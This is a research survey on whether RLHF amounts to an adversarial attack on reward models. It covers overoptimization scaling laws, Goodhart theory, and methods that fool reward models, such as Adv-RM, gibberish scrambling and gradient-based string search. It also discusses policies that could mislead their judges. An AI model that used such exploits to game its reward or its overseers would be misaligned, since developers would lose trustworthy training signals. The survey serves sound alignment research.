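∇(average score) = Σ *r*(*y*) ∇π(*y*)

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π(*y*) = π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*), and substituting this in produces an average over the policy's own responses:

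∇(average score) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*) = E[*r* ∇log π]

So the optimizer can estimate the gradient by sampling responses, finding the change in the weights that would make each one more likely, multiplying that change by the response's score, and averaging the results. This doesn't require the derivative of *r*. To include the KL penalty, the optimizer replaces *r* with *r* − λ log(π/π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy. (Differentiating the penalty also yields the average of ∇log π, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1.) PPO builds on this estimate and adds ways to keep each update small.

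Ilyas and colleagues attack an image classifier that reveals only its output probabilities. They choose a wrong class as the target and try to raise *F*, the probability that the classifier gives to it. Their method, natural evolution strategies, is one of the score-based attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list. It makes *n* noisy copies of the current image *x*, each of the form *x* + σδ, where δ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. The copies correspond to the responses, and the image's pixels correspond to the policy's weights. The derivation above then applies unchanged and gives E[*F* ∇log π], where π is now the distribution of noisy copies.

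For this kind of noise, ∇log π is simply δ/σ, so the estimate becomes:

gradient ≈ (1/σ*n*) × the sum of δ × *F*(*x* + σδ) over the *n* copies

If adding a particular pattern of noise raises the target class's probability, the attack moves the image towards that pattern. After each step, it clips the image so that no pixel differs too much from the original. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on 1,000 test images with randomly chosen target classes, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 0.05. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries.

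Because they share a formula, a policy optimizer can search the way a score-only attacker does. This doesn't establish that RLHF is an attack, since Ilyas and colleagues took the formula from a general method for optimizing functions whose derivatives are unavailable. The attack's search distribution also has no further use once the attack has produced one altered image, whereas in RLHF the search distribution is the policy, which the developer then deploys on prompts that weren't used in training.

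### What an attack maximizes

The objectives differ in how the truth enters them. Carlini and colleagues write a common measure of robustness as:

E[ max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ]

Here *x*′ ranges over inputs close to a natural input *x*, *f* is the classifier, *L* measures how wrong its answer is, and *y* is the true label. The attacker therefore searches for the nearby input on which the classifier's answer is most wrong.

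In a targeted attack like the one above, the true label enters through the constraint. The objective only maximizes the score of the chosen class, but if the attacker has to stay close to a photograph of a cat, the only way to get the answer "dog" is to cause a mistake. Without that constraint, the attacker could submit a photograph of a dog. RLHF has no such constraint, so the policy optimizer can raise the reward by finding responses that are actually good.

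One can split the proxy reward into two parts:

proxy reward = gold reward + error

RLHF trains a policy to maximize the reward model's score, which is the sum of the response's true quality and the reward model's error. An extra point from a better response counts as much as an extra point from a mistake, whereas an attack on the reward model maximizes only the error.

The three-response example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each response has one adjustable weight and a probability proportional to the exponential of that weight. The formula E[*r* ∇log π] then gives each weight a push equal to the response's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. The table compares RLHF with an attacker who has the same starting policy and KL penalty but maximizes proxy reward minus gold reward.

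| | Error (proxy − gold) | First push, RLHF | First push, attack | Probability at λ = 0.5, RLHF | Probability at λ = 0.5, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (vague) | 0 | −0.1825 | −0.0036 | 0.133 | 0.226 |
| B (sound) | 0 | +0.1797 | −0.0004 | 0.807 | 0.025 |
| C (fabricated) | 4 | +0.0028 | +0.0040 | 0.060 | 0.749 |

At the start, RLHF pushes the sound response up about 64 times as hard as the fabricated one. The attack pushes the sound response down because that response contains no error to exploit. With λ = 0.5, mean gold reward ends at 1.56 under RLHF and at −0.70 under the attack. If C deserved its score of 3, the attack would have nothing to maximize and would leave the policy unchanged, while RLHF would proceed exactly as before.

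Once training has used up the honest improvements, RLHF can move the policy in the same direction as an attack, even though it isn't designed to target error. Suppose there is no penalty and the policy has reached 99% B and 1% C. The average score is now 2.01, slightly above B's score, so RLHF pushes B down by 0.0099 and C up by the same amount. The attack would push in the same direction, but four times as hard. C is now the only way to score higher. In a real model, there may be many better honest responses still to find, so this point could come much later or not at all.

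An attacker also needs information that the policy optimizer lacks. Maximizing the reward model's error requires the gold reward or a substitute for it. Image researchers get a substitute from the cap on pixel changes, but text has no equally simple rule. A developer can build a substitute and deliberately train a policy to expose a reward model's mistakes, as the method Adv-RM does, and this would be an attack in the ordinary sense. A standard RLHF run has only the reward model's scores. The policy itself may have more information than the optimizer, since a language model that invents a source might internally represent that the source doesn't exist.

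Gilmer and colleagues call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, which seems right, because an attacker treats the classifier's output as a target. But an adversarial example is a kind of input to a model, and it is a case of adversarial Goodhart only if the proxy failed for a particular reason. In RLHF, a response could fool the reward model even if the policy that produced it had no goal.

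| | Adversarial Goodhart | Adversarial example, by origin | Adversarial example, by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An agent other than the regulator | An attacker who supplies an input | Possibly nobody |
| What they must know | Usually that the regulator selects or rewards by the metric; less in a non-causal cobra effect | Anything from the model's full weights to almost nothing | Nothing |
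| Whose goals differ | The agent's and the regulator's | The attacker's and the defender's | Possibly nobody's |
| What fails | The relation between the metric and the regulator's goal | The model's output on that input, if the attack succeeds | The model's output on that input |

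## The view that the policy is not an adversary

People who think the policy is not an adversary argue that a flawed reward model and strong selection are enough to explain overoptimization. On this view, the policy doesn't need to have a goal or know that a reward model exists. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens under pressure and is "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". Much of the evidence for this view comes from a single OpenAI experiment and follow-up experiments.

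### How gold reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges, because finding the point at which gold reward starts to fall takes a very large number of quality judgements and human judgements are expensive. They treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. Then they optimized against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters, and most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

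Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues described the two curves in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The starting policy's gold reward is set to zero. α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α is how fast gold reward rises at first, and β is how strongly the curve bends back down.

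For best-of-n, the usual formula for the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which depends only on the number of samples, *n*. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (values invented for easy arithmetic), the curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the KL divergence is *d*² = 6.25. That corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 samples.

| Samples (*n*) | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
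| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred samples, and the decline afterwards is slow because *d* grows slowly with *n*. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

The best-of-n formula passed a fairly strict test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to 1,000 samples, and it still fitted when they ran an experiment with up to 60,000. Their test of the reinforcement-learning formula was weaker, because they chose its form by experimenting with the same data they were fitting.

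The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

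### What the two coefficients represent

Gao and colleagues also asked which of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories their curves belong to. They began with regressional Goodhart, in its simplest form: proxy reward equals gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If gold reward is also normally distributed, then

expected gold reward = mean gold + (proxy − mean proxy) × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

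With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, a response that scores 3 above average on the proxy is, on average, only 2.4 above average on gold reward. A higher proxy score still predicts a higher gold score at every level, so noise of this sort makes gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy suggests but can never make gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

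The fall must have another cause, and they expect it to be mostly extremal Goodhart, which they associate with β. For example, if longer answers were always better among the responses the proxy was trained on, the proxy may keep rewarding length in answers that are far too long. β shrank smoothly as the proxy models got bigger. This fits their interpretation reasonably well, since a bigger reward model should score unfamiliar responses more accurately, but they didn't separately measure how far the proxy's accuracy dropped on such responses.

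They expected causal Goodhart to look much like the regressional kind. Adversarial Goodhart, which they define as the policy actively manipulating the proxy, they expected to be absent, because the models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". (They add that their curves may break down once models are.)

### The same fall without any training

The best-of-n results support the view without relying on that judgement about ability. As in the three-response example, the policy's weights never changed, so the policy could not have learned which mistakes a particular proxy makes, but gold reward still fell.

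Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. If many bidders estimate what an item is worth, the highest bid probably comes from someone who overestimated it, even if every bidder is honest. They tested the comparison on a fixed 1.4-billion-parameter language model, with 12,600 responses per prompt, a gold model trained on human preferences and much smaller proxies. In some runs gold reward rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In others optimizing the proxy lowered gold reward from the start, so the best choice was not to optimize at all.

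Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so even a small error in the proxy can lead it to choose a bad response. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a bad response turns up 2% of the time and scores 0.64, just ahead of a good one at 0.62. With 35 samples, the bad response is more likely than not to appear at least once, and it is selected whenever it does. Its true acceptability is 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the good one.

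Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that mean gold reward changes direction at most once as sampling gets more aggressive. This would make the rise and fall close to a mathematical necessity, but the theorem covers every bounded gold reward, which seems too strong. The earlier three-response example can be extended with a fourth response that has a gold reward of 3, gets the highest proxy score, and occurs once in 100,000 draws, with C slightly rarer to make room for it. Mean gold reward is then about 1.8 with 30 draws, −0.8 with 5,000 and 3.0 with a million, so it changes direction twice. The result does hold for best-of-n if gold reward changes direction at most once as proxy reward rises, and this weaker version is enough for the argument that the policy is not an adversary.

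If PPO training had made the policy adversarial, so that it sought out the proxy's errors, trained policies in Gao and colleagues' experiment should have got less gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy score. They did at first, but they later reached a higher peak gold reward. The two methods look quite different at the same KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods because PPO needs far more of it for the same improvement.

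In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization," Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A more capable adversary should do more damage, and they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better. Drawing on Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account of RLHF, they suggest that a larger policy may just be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it started from. The result is only weak evidence that the policy is not an adversary, because two sizes are too few to show a trend and neither model was very capable.

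### Theories with no agent in them

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law tries to explain which kinds of error make optimization harmful. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error and ask how often the error is very large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows, so very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare.

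They prove that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with as high a mean proxy reward as one likes and as small a KL divergence as one likes. The proof picks a high threshold *t* and raises the total probability of all responses that score above it to *c*/*t*. Each of them scores at least *t*, so together they add at least about *c* to the mean. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

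(*c*/*t*) × log[(*c*/*t*) / original probability of exceeding *t*]

The table gives the cost of raising mean proxy reward by about 10 in this way, for a heavy tail and a light one.

| Threshold *t* | New probability | KL cost if the tail is *t*⁻³ | KL cost if the tail is exp(−*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 from the starting policy, however high the threshold is. With the heavy tail, the required divergence is close to zero, because the policy has to give a greatly overrated response only once in 100,000 times. The policy is then nearly the same as the starting policy, so mean gold reward hardly improves if gold reward is light-tailed. A KL penalty can't prevent this. However, the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues are clear that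 the result of an actual training run depends on how training proceeds.

They also prove that if gold reward and error are independent and both light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises mean gold reward without limit, so there would be no overoptimization.

To see which case is realistic, they scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two open reward models and also searched for sequences with extreme scores, using an algorithm designed for attacking language models. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. For one of the models, a policy that 1% of the time used the highest-scoring sequence they found would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know the error's tail in advance, so harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose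 AI. That may be right for future reward signals, but the measurements from the two reward models make heavy tails a less likely explanation of the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is probably that error and gold reward are not independent, because the responses that a proxy overrates most tend to be bad. They did not test this, and they mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. Dependence can limit mean gold reward even when the error averages zero at every level of gold reward, as one of their examples shows. In it, gold reward follows a standard normal distribution, and only responses with gold reward between −1 and 1 have any error. That error is larger than the natural variation in quality, so extreme proxy scores come almost entirely from those responses. However strongly one selects for proxy score,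 mean gold reward ends up no higher than 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same division between independent and dependent errors. In one of their models, the goal value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of it and follows a heavy-tailed power law. As selection on the measure gets stricter, the average goal value rises, then drops back towards its value with no selection, because the measure is now high only when the error is enormous, and an independent error gives no information about the goal. Independent errors can therefore erase all the gains from optimization, but they can't leave the developer worse off than at the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case with dependent errors in which the average goal value falls without limit. In that case, the error has the same average and variance at every goal value, but a thicker tail for worse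 options.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and distinguishes four outcomes. In the best case, the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation between measure and goal fades among top-scoring options, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it approaches its minimum.

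Majka and El-Mhamdi get the benign outcome when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, whether or not the two are correlated. The expected goal value is then a linear function of the measure, so it can't rise and then fall. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires the relation between proxy and gold to change along the way, which is what extremal Goodhart means. Majka and El-Mhamdi get the strong outcome in an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is low. The goal falls faster in that example when the error's tail is lighter, so the heaviness of the tail isn't enough to predict how badly the goal will suffer.

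None of these models contains an agent that wants the proxy to fail, so they show that overoptimization can happen without an adversary. Majka and El-Mhamdi do not consider a malicious or adversarial player and leave that case to future work.

### A larger repetition in 2026

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better gold scores, but they had no clean formula for the size of the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only about 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000.

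For the smallest proxy, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. That difference is too small to separate them clearly, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fitted very slightly better. For the two larger proxies, the square-root formula had a clearer advantage when the labels had no noise. Growth in direct proportion to the amount of data fitted badly in every case.

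Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a very simple model, in which somebody picks from a list of options whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution, using comparisons between pairs of them. The gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the spread of true values, *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of options relevant to a given prompt. For small *K* the limit grows with √*K*, as gold reward does at first in Gao and colleagues' curves. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify anything better.

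The model includes only selection and still predicts the peak very well, which is good evidence for the statistical view. But it explains only how high gold reward can go, not why gold reward falls afterwards, since the limit levels off without declining. The experiments also used only best-of-n and a calculation that approximates the ideal KL-penalized policy by reweighting samples from a fixed model. The formula still needs to be tested with human preferences and with policies that have actually been trained.

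### What this evidence cannot rule out

Gao and colleagues assumed that their models were too weak to be adversaries. They didn't test this, for example by checking whether a trained policy could predict the proxy's scores or recognize a response that the proxy overrated. The assumption is very plausible for language models from 2022 with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but nothing in the curves supports extending it to more capable models.

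The best-of-n argument doesn't depend on this assumption. It shows that gold reward can fall without an adversary, but a trained policy could still be one, because training gives it information about the reward model that a fixed policy never gets. The comparison between PPO and best-of-n helps address this possibility, though again only for the models that Gao and colleagues trained.

Their gold reward was also the output of a model, built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies. If both models overrated the same responses, the experiment would have recorded a real failure as a success. They acknowledge that reward models may share errors. They also say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the judge is assumed to be always right, the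 experiment can't detect a policy that misleads it, which is the behaviour one would most want to check for in a suspected adversary. Larger gold models, like the one that Aouad and colleagues used, don't remove this problem.

Finally, a good fit is weak evidence about causes. Average gold reward and KL divergence depend only on the probability the policy gives each response. A policy with unfortunate habits of phrasing and a policy that works out what its grader overrates could therefore lie at the same point on Gao and colleagues' curve. Distinguishing them would require evidence about how each policy produces its responses.

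## The view that training is an attack whatever the policy knows

For some purposes it doesn't matter which of those two policies a developer has. If a reward model overrates fabricated sources, training will produce fabricated sources whether the policy has worked out the mistake or just drifted into it. People who call training an attack start from this point. They use "adversary" to mean whatever pushes a model's inputs towards its errors during optimization, and they think something can be an adversary without having a goal or knowing anything.

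### An adversary defined by its role

In the three-response example, the reward model is right about 99.9% of the starting policy's responses. After training with λ = 0.2, the unchanged reward model is right about only 40% of the trained policy's responses. A new group of users might also make a reward model less accurate, but could just as easily make it more accurate. Training moves probability towards high scores, whether or not they are deserved. The reward model's average error is therefore a poor guide to how training will turn out. The outcome depends on how badly the reward model overrates the responses that training can reach, as it does when somebody attacks a model on purpose.

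Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early version of this argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote that "in some sense" a machine-learning system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", because it would like to exploit any problem in the reward, whatever the designer intended. The hedge "in some sense" suggests that they didn't mean "would like" as a literal claim about the system's wishes. One of their examples is an evolutionary search, which has no mind. It was meant to find a circuit that could keep time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer.

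*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses "adversarial relationship" to describe every kind of reward hacking, including a cleaning robot that closes its eyes so that it sees no mess. It counts adversarial examples as only one kind, which can occur when a neural network computes the reward, and it lists Goodhart's law as a separate cause. So the phrase does not refer to adversarial Goodhart, and it is not a claim about adversarial examples.

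Amodei and colleagues worried that the learner may be powerful while the reward function is static. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, which would look for situations that the learner rates highly and a person rates badly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes something close to this a decade later. A "Hacker" policy searches a frozen reward model for exploits while an "Auditor" learns to detect them from the reward model's internal representations. The Auditor then suppresses the reward for suspicious responses during ordinary RLHF. None of this requires the policy in the final stage to know that it is exploiting anything.

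This use of "adversary" is much broader than the taxonomies' use, which requires an agent with its own goal. It covers best-of-n sampling, where a program that only compares scores can select for the reward model's errors. Supporters of the view can accept that, since the developer gets the bad response whether or not the program has a goal. But calling such a program an adversary gives no reason to expect it to behave differently after training, and that change in behavior is the main worry about the adversaries in *Embedded Agency*.

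### Incentive and ability without a mind

The research nonprofit FAR.AI developed the argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for making an AI system safe use a second system, a "helper", to train or check the main one. In RLHF, the helper is the reward model. FAR.AI then asks whether the main system has the incentive and the ability to exploit the helper's mistakes.

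The incentive can come from training that maximizes the helper's output, or from the main system's situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is in training or testing. Ability depends on computing power and on information about the helper, which can range from a general idea of how it works, to the chance to query it, to full access to its weights.

The essay rates RLHF "medium" for ability and "high" for incentive, and concludes that the risk of exploitation is high. Imitation learning, which trains a system to copy examples, gets the same rating for ability but a low one for incentive, so its risk is only low to medium. The essay calls these ratings subjective, but the comparison still makes a fairly clear case for the role-based view. The same network could go through either kind of training, and its incentive would depend on what the training rewards, not on what the network knows.

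Developers can also create this incentive by accident. A tool that only audits a finished model gives that model no training signal. But if developers abandon or adjust training runs when the audit results look bad, they select for models that pass, and some of those may pass because the tool made a mistake.

The essay goes too far when it says that exploiting the helper is part of the main system's training objective in RLHF. The objective rewards honest improvements just as much, so a more accurate claim would be that it does nothing to discourage exploitation.

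The essay also remarks that the "adversary" in practice might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. The remark makes explicit that an adversary doesn't need a mind, but it comes in a passage about the limits of an adversary's ability. A simple process may be an adversary and still find far fewer errors than a clever attacker would.

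How much this matters depends on how easy the errors are to find. The essay's best evidence that capable systems can have errors that are easy to find comes from the Go program KataGo. Researchers trained an attacking policy with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Go is a two-player game, so KataGo's developers had strong reason to make it hard to exploit, and it was trained against opponents much more than a reward model is.

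### What a deliberate attack on reward models finds

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether a trained policy could find such errors in reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, needs two reward models, the target and a second one that serves as a rough substitute for the truth. They put both scores on a common scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the target scores a response above the starting policy's average for that prompt, the attacking policy receives:

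reward = target's score − *w* × second model's score

The weight *w* was 8, 10 or 12. A response that misses the threshold always gets a lower reward than one that meets it. With *w* = 10, a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 1 + 20 = 21. A response that scores 3 on both models, and is probably excellent, gets 3 − 30 = −27. An ordinary policy optimizer then trains the policy, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to maximize this reward.

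Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the attacking response to another response and the judges disagreed. They ran the same test on an ordinary RLHF policy, deliberately over-optimized by training for three times as many steps as gave the best results. The table gives the success rates according to human judges, who assessed 50 examples for each method.

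| Reward model | Adv-RM | Over-optimized RLHF policy | What Adv-RM exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Responses that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | Responses without punctuation |

So large reward models that do well on benchmarks have serious errors, and a fairly small policy can reach them. But ordinary RLHF mostly didn't reach them, even after training for far too long, and some of its 18–24% may just be disagreement about which response is better.

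The contrast was sharper in a synthetic test, where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. On new prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time and the over-optimized policy succeeded 7.6% of the time. Under a stricter criterion that required a gold reward far below normal, the rates were 100% and 1.3%. The comparison somewhat favors Adv-RM, because it made four attempts per prompt and kept the one where the two reward models disagreed most. Even so, the over-optimized policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

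The attack also depended on weighting one reward model more heavily than the other. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted them equally, success under the strict criterion fell from 93% to 16% on the training prompts. This suggests that not every optimizer that raised the score would have found the worst errors.

### From a deliberate attack to an ordinary training run

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores with a different attack, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which is a faster version of an algorithm for finding text that bypasses language models' safeguards. They used it to find high-scoring strings of 133 tokens (words and pieces of words) for the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. Unlike a policy optimizer, this kind of attack uses the target model's gradients to decide which tokens to change.

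The best string scored 2.24, but the starting policy, Llama 2-chat, would almost never write it. The natural logarithm of its probability was about −1,340, which corresponds to one chance in 10⁵⁸². This is why using the string even 1% of the time costs so much KL divergence:

0.01 × [log(0.01) + 1,340] ≈ 13.35

Under a KL penalty, the resulting gain of about 0.026 in mean reward exceeds the penalty only if λ is below 0.026/13.35, or about 0.002. Kwa and colleagues note that the policy could gain far more reward from the same divergence by favouring high-scoring responses in general.

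Removing the penalty doesn't make the string easy to find either. A policy optimizer learns only from responses the policy gives, so it could reach the string only through a long series of intermediate responses, each scoring well enough for training to reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues didn't run RLHF to see whether this happens. They also searched only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings and say a stronger method might find higher scores.

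Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, show that a policy optimizer can move a policy very far given the right starting point. In one version of their attack, a policy writes a response, and a fixed random scrambling replaces nearly every token before the reward model reads it. The reward model therefore receives nonsense even if the policy's answer was fluent. A standard policy optimizer then trains the policy on the reward model's score alone, with no KL penalty or second reward model.

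Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on a leading benchmark for reward models. It gave GPT-5's reference answers a mean score of 17.5. Before training, the scrambled responses averaged −18.2, and about 1% of them beat the reference answer to the same prompt. After training, they averaged 43.8, and all 800 beat the reference answer. Strings of random tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat the reference answer, so the reward model overrates only particular kinds of nonsense, which the optimizer had to find.

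This is probably the best evidence that a policy can fill the adversary's role without understanding. The training objective was the ordinary one without its penalty, and nothing in it referred to errors. The policy was never shown the scrambled text, so it couldn't read the reward model's input. It learned only that some of its outputs scored better than others.

However, the scrambling also left the policy almost no way to raise its score by giving better answers, since it would have had to learn to write text that the scrambling happened to turn into good English. Almost every score increase it could reach therefore relied on an error in the reward model, as in an image attack with a cap on pixel changes. An ordinary RLHF run starts from fluent text, which the policy can usually improve in ways that deserve a higher score. Zhang and colleagues didn't run ordinary RLHF against the same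 reward model, so their experiment can't show how often it would end up at gibberish.

In a second version of the attack, the reward model decodes the policy's token numbers with a different vocabulary. When Zhang and colleagues cut the policy's responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the mean score fell from above 30 to about 7. The optimizer had received scores only for whole responses, and 2,048 tokens was the maximum length in training. It seems to have found an error that affected full-length responses but hardly affected slightly shorter ones.

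Ordinary RLHF usually finds exploits that look quite different. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples including an overly cautious refusal and long-winded answers about Christmas traditions and cacti. A reader might find these responses annoying but wouldn't mistake them for gibberish.

The attack and ordinary RLHF still seem to exploit somewhat related errors. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 responses from their attack to the preference data, each marked as worse than an ordinary response to the same prompt, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Ordinary RLHF against the new reward model also kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as before. If the errors were unrelated, training against the attack shouldn't have helped with ordinary RLHF.

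The method mostly stopped performance from falling, and the best gold reward in the synthetic test rose only slightly. The whole procedure took about three times as much computing power as standard RLHF. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Policies trained against its hardened reward models tended to move less per token from the starting model, and an AI judge preferred their responses. Stronger hardening did not significantly increase the judge's preference further.

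The retrained reward model may have learned to distrust any text that looks unlike the starting policy's, which would slow overoptimization of any kind and could explain these results without any overlap in specific errors. Bukharin and colleagues partly address this by comparing their method with one that adds randomly chosen responses to other prompts as bad examples. That method also worked well, but RLHF was less stable with it, so the deliberately found errors seem to have taught the reward model something more.

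The evidence supports a weaker claim than "training is an attack". Training and a deliberate attack can use the same search method, and both can find real errors in the reward model, but a standard training run finds fewer and milder ones as long as genuine improvements remain. Treating the optimizer as an attacker is therefore useful for estimating the worst case, but not for predicting the outcome of an ordinary run.

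### Whether fresh feedback removes the problem

In all these experiments, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it. If the developer instead collects human feedback throughout training, as Leike and colleagues suggest, people judge some of the responses that exploit an error in the reward model, and the next reward model scores such responses lower.

On this argument, a reward model doesn't have to be robust everywhere, only roughly right about the current policy's responses for long enough to make the next improvement. The policy is the product, so it doesn't matter if an attacker could still fool the last reward model after training has ended. If the reward model is less robust, the developer needs more human judgements. The people giving those judgements do have to be hard to fool, but that is a separate requirement.

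*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that feedback during training helps, but argues that the main system may exploit the helper faster than people can correct it, or may learn to trick the people instead. A modest number of corrections may be enough if the reward model learns a general lesson from each one. But if it needs a separate correction for most errors, the number could grow exponentially, and the developer might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human judgements.

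Experience with adversarial training gives some support to the pessimistic view, since image classifiers trained on attacks for years have become harder to fool but remain vulnerable. It is not obvious why RLHF, where this process happens by accident, should do better. However, RLHF has worked well commercially, and larger models seem to need fewer samples. How far that success extends depends on what the training is for. Bringing out an ability the starting model already has may take few steps, while teaching it something no person can demonstrate may take many more, each with a new opportunity to exploit the reward model.

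### What extra rounds of feedback are worth

Gao and colleagues provide a way to put numbers on the disagreement. Their formula for reinforcement learning, gold reward = *d*(α − β log *d*), applies to a single fixed reward model. Suppose the developer divides the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. One round covers *d*/*k* and adds:

(*d*/*k*) × [α − β log(*d*/*k*)]

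Adding up *k* of these gives:

gold reward = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

The benefit of the extra rounds is therefore β*d* log *k*. The table gives an example with α = 1 and β = 0.5 (values invented for easy arithmetic) at *d* = 7.39, where a single round of training has lost everything it gained.

| Rounds (*k*) | Distance per round | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
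| 4 | 1.85 | 5.12 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 7.68 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 10.24 |

The first extra round helps a lot, but each further gain of 2.56 requires doubling the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. If every round needed that many new comparisons, 16 rounds would take 32,000, although a developer who kept the earlier data could probably manage with fewer.

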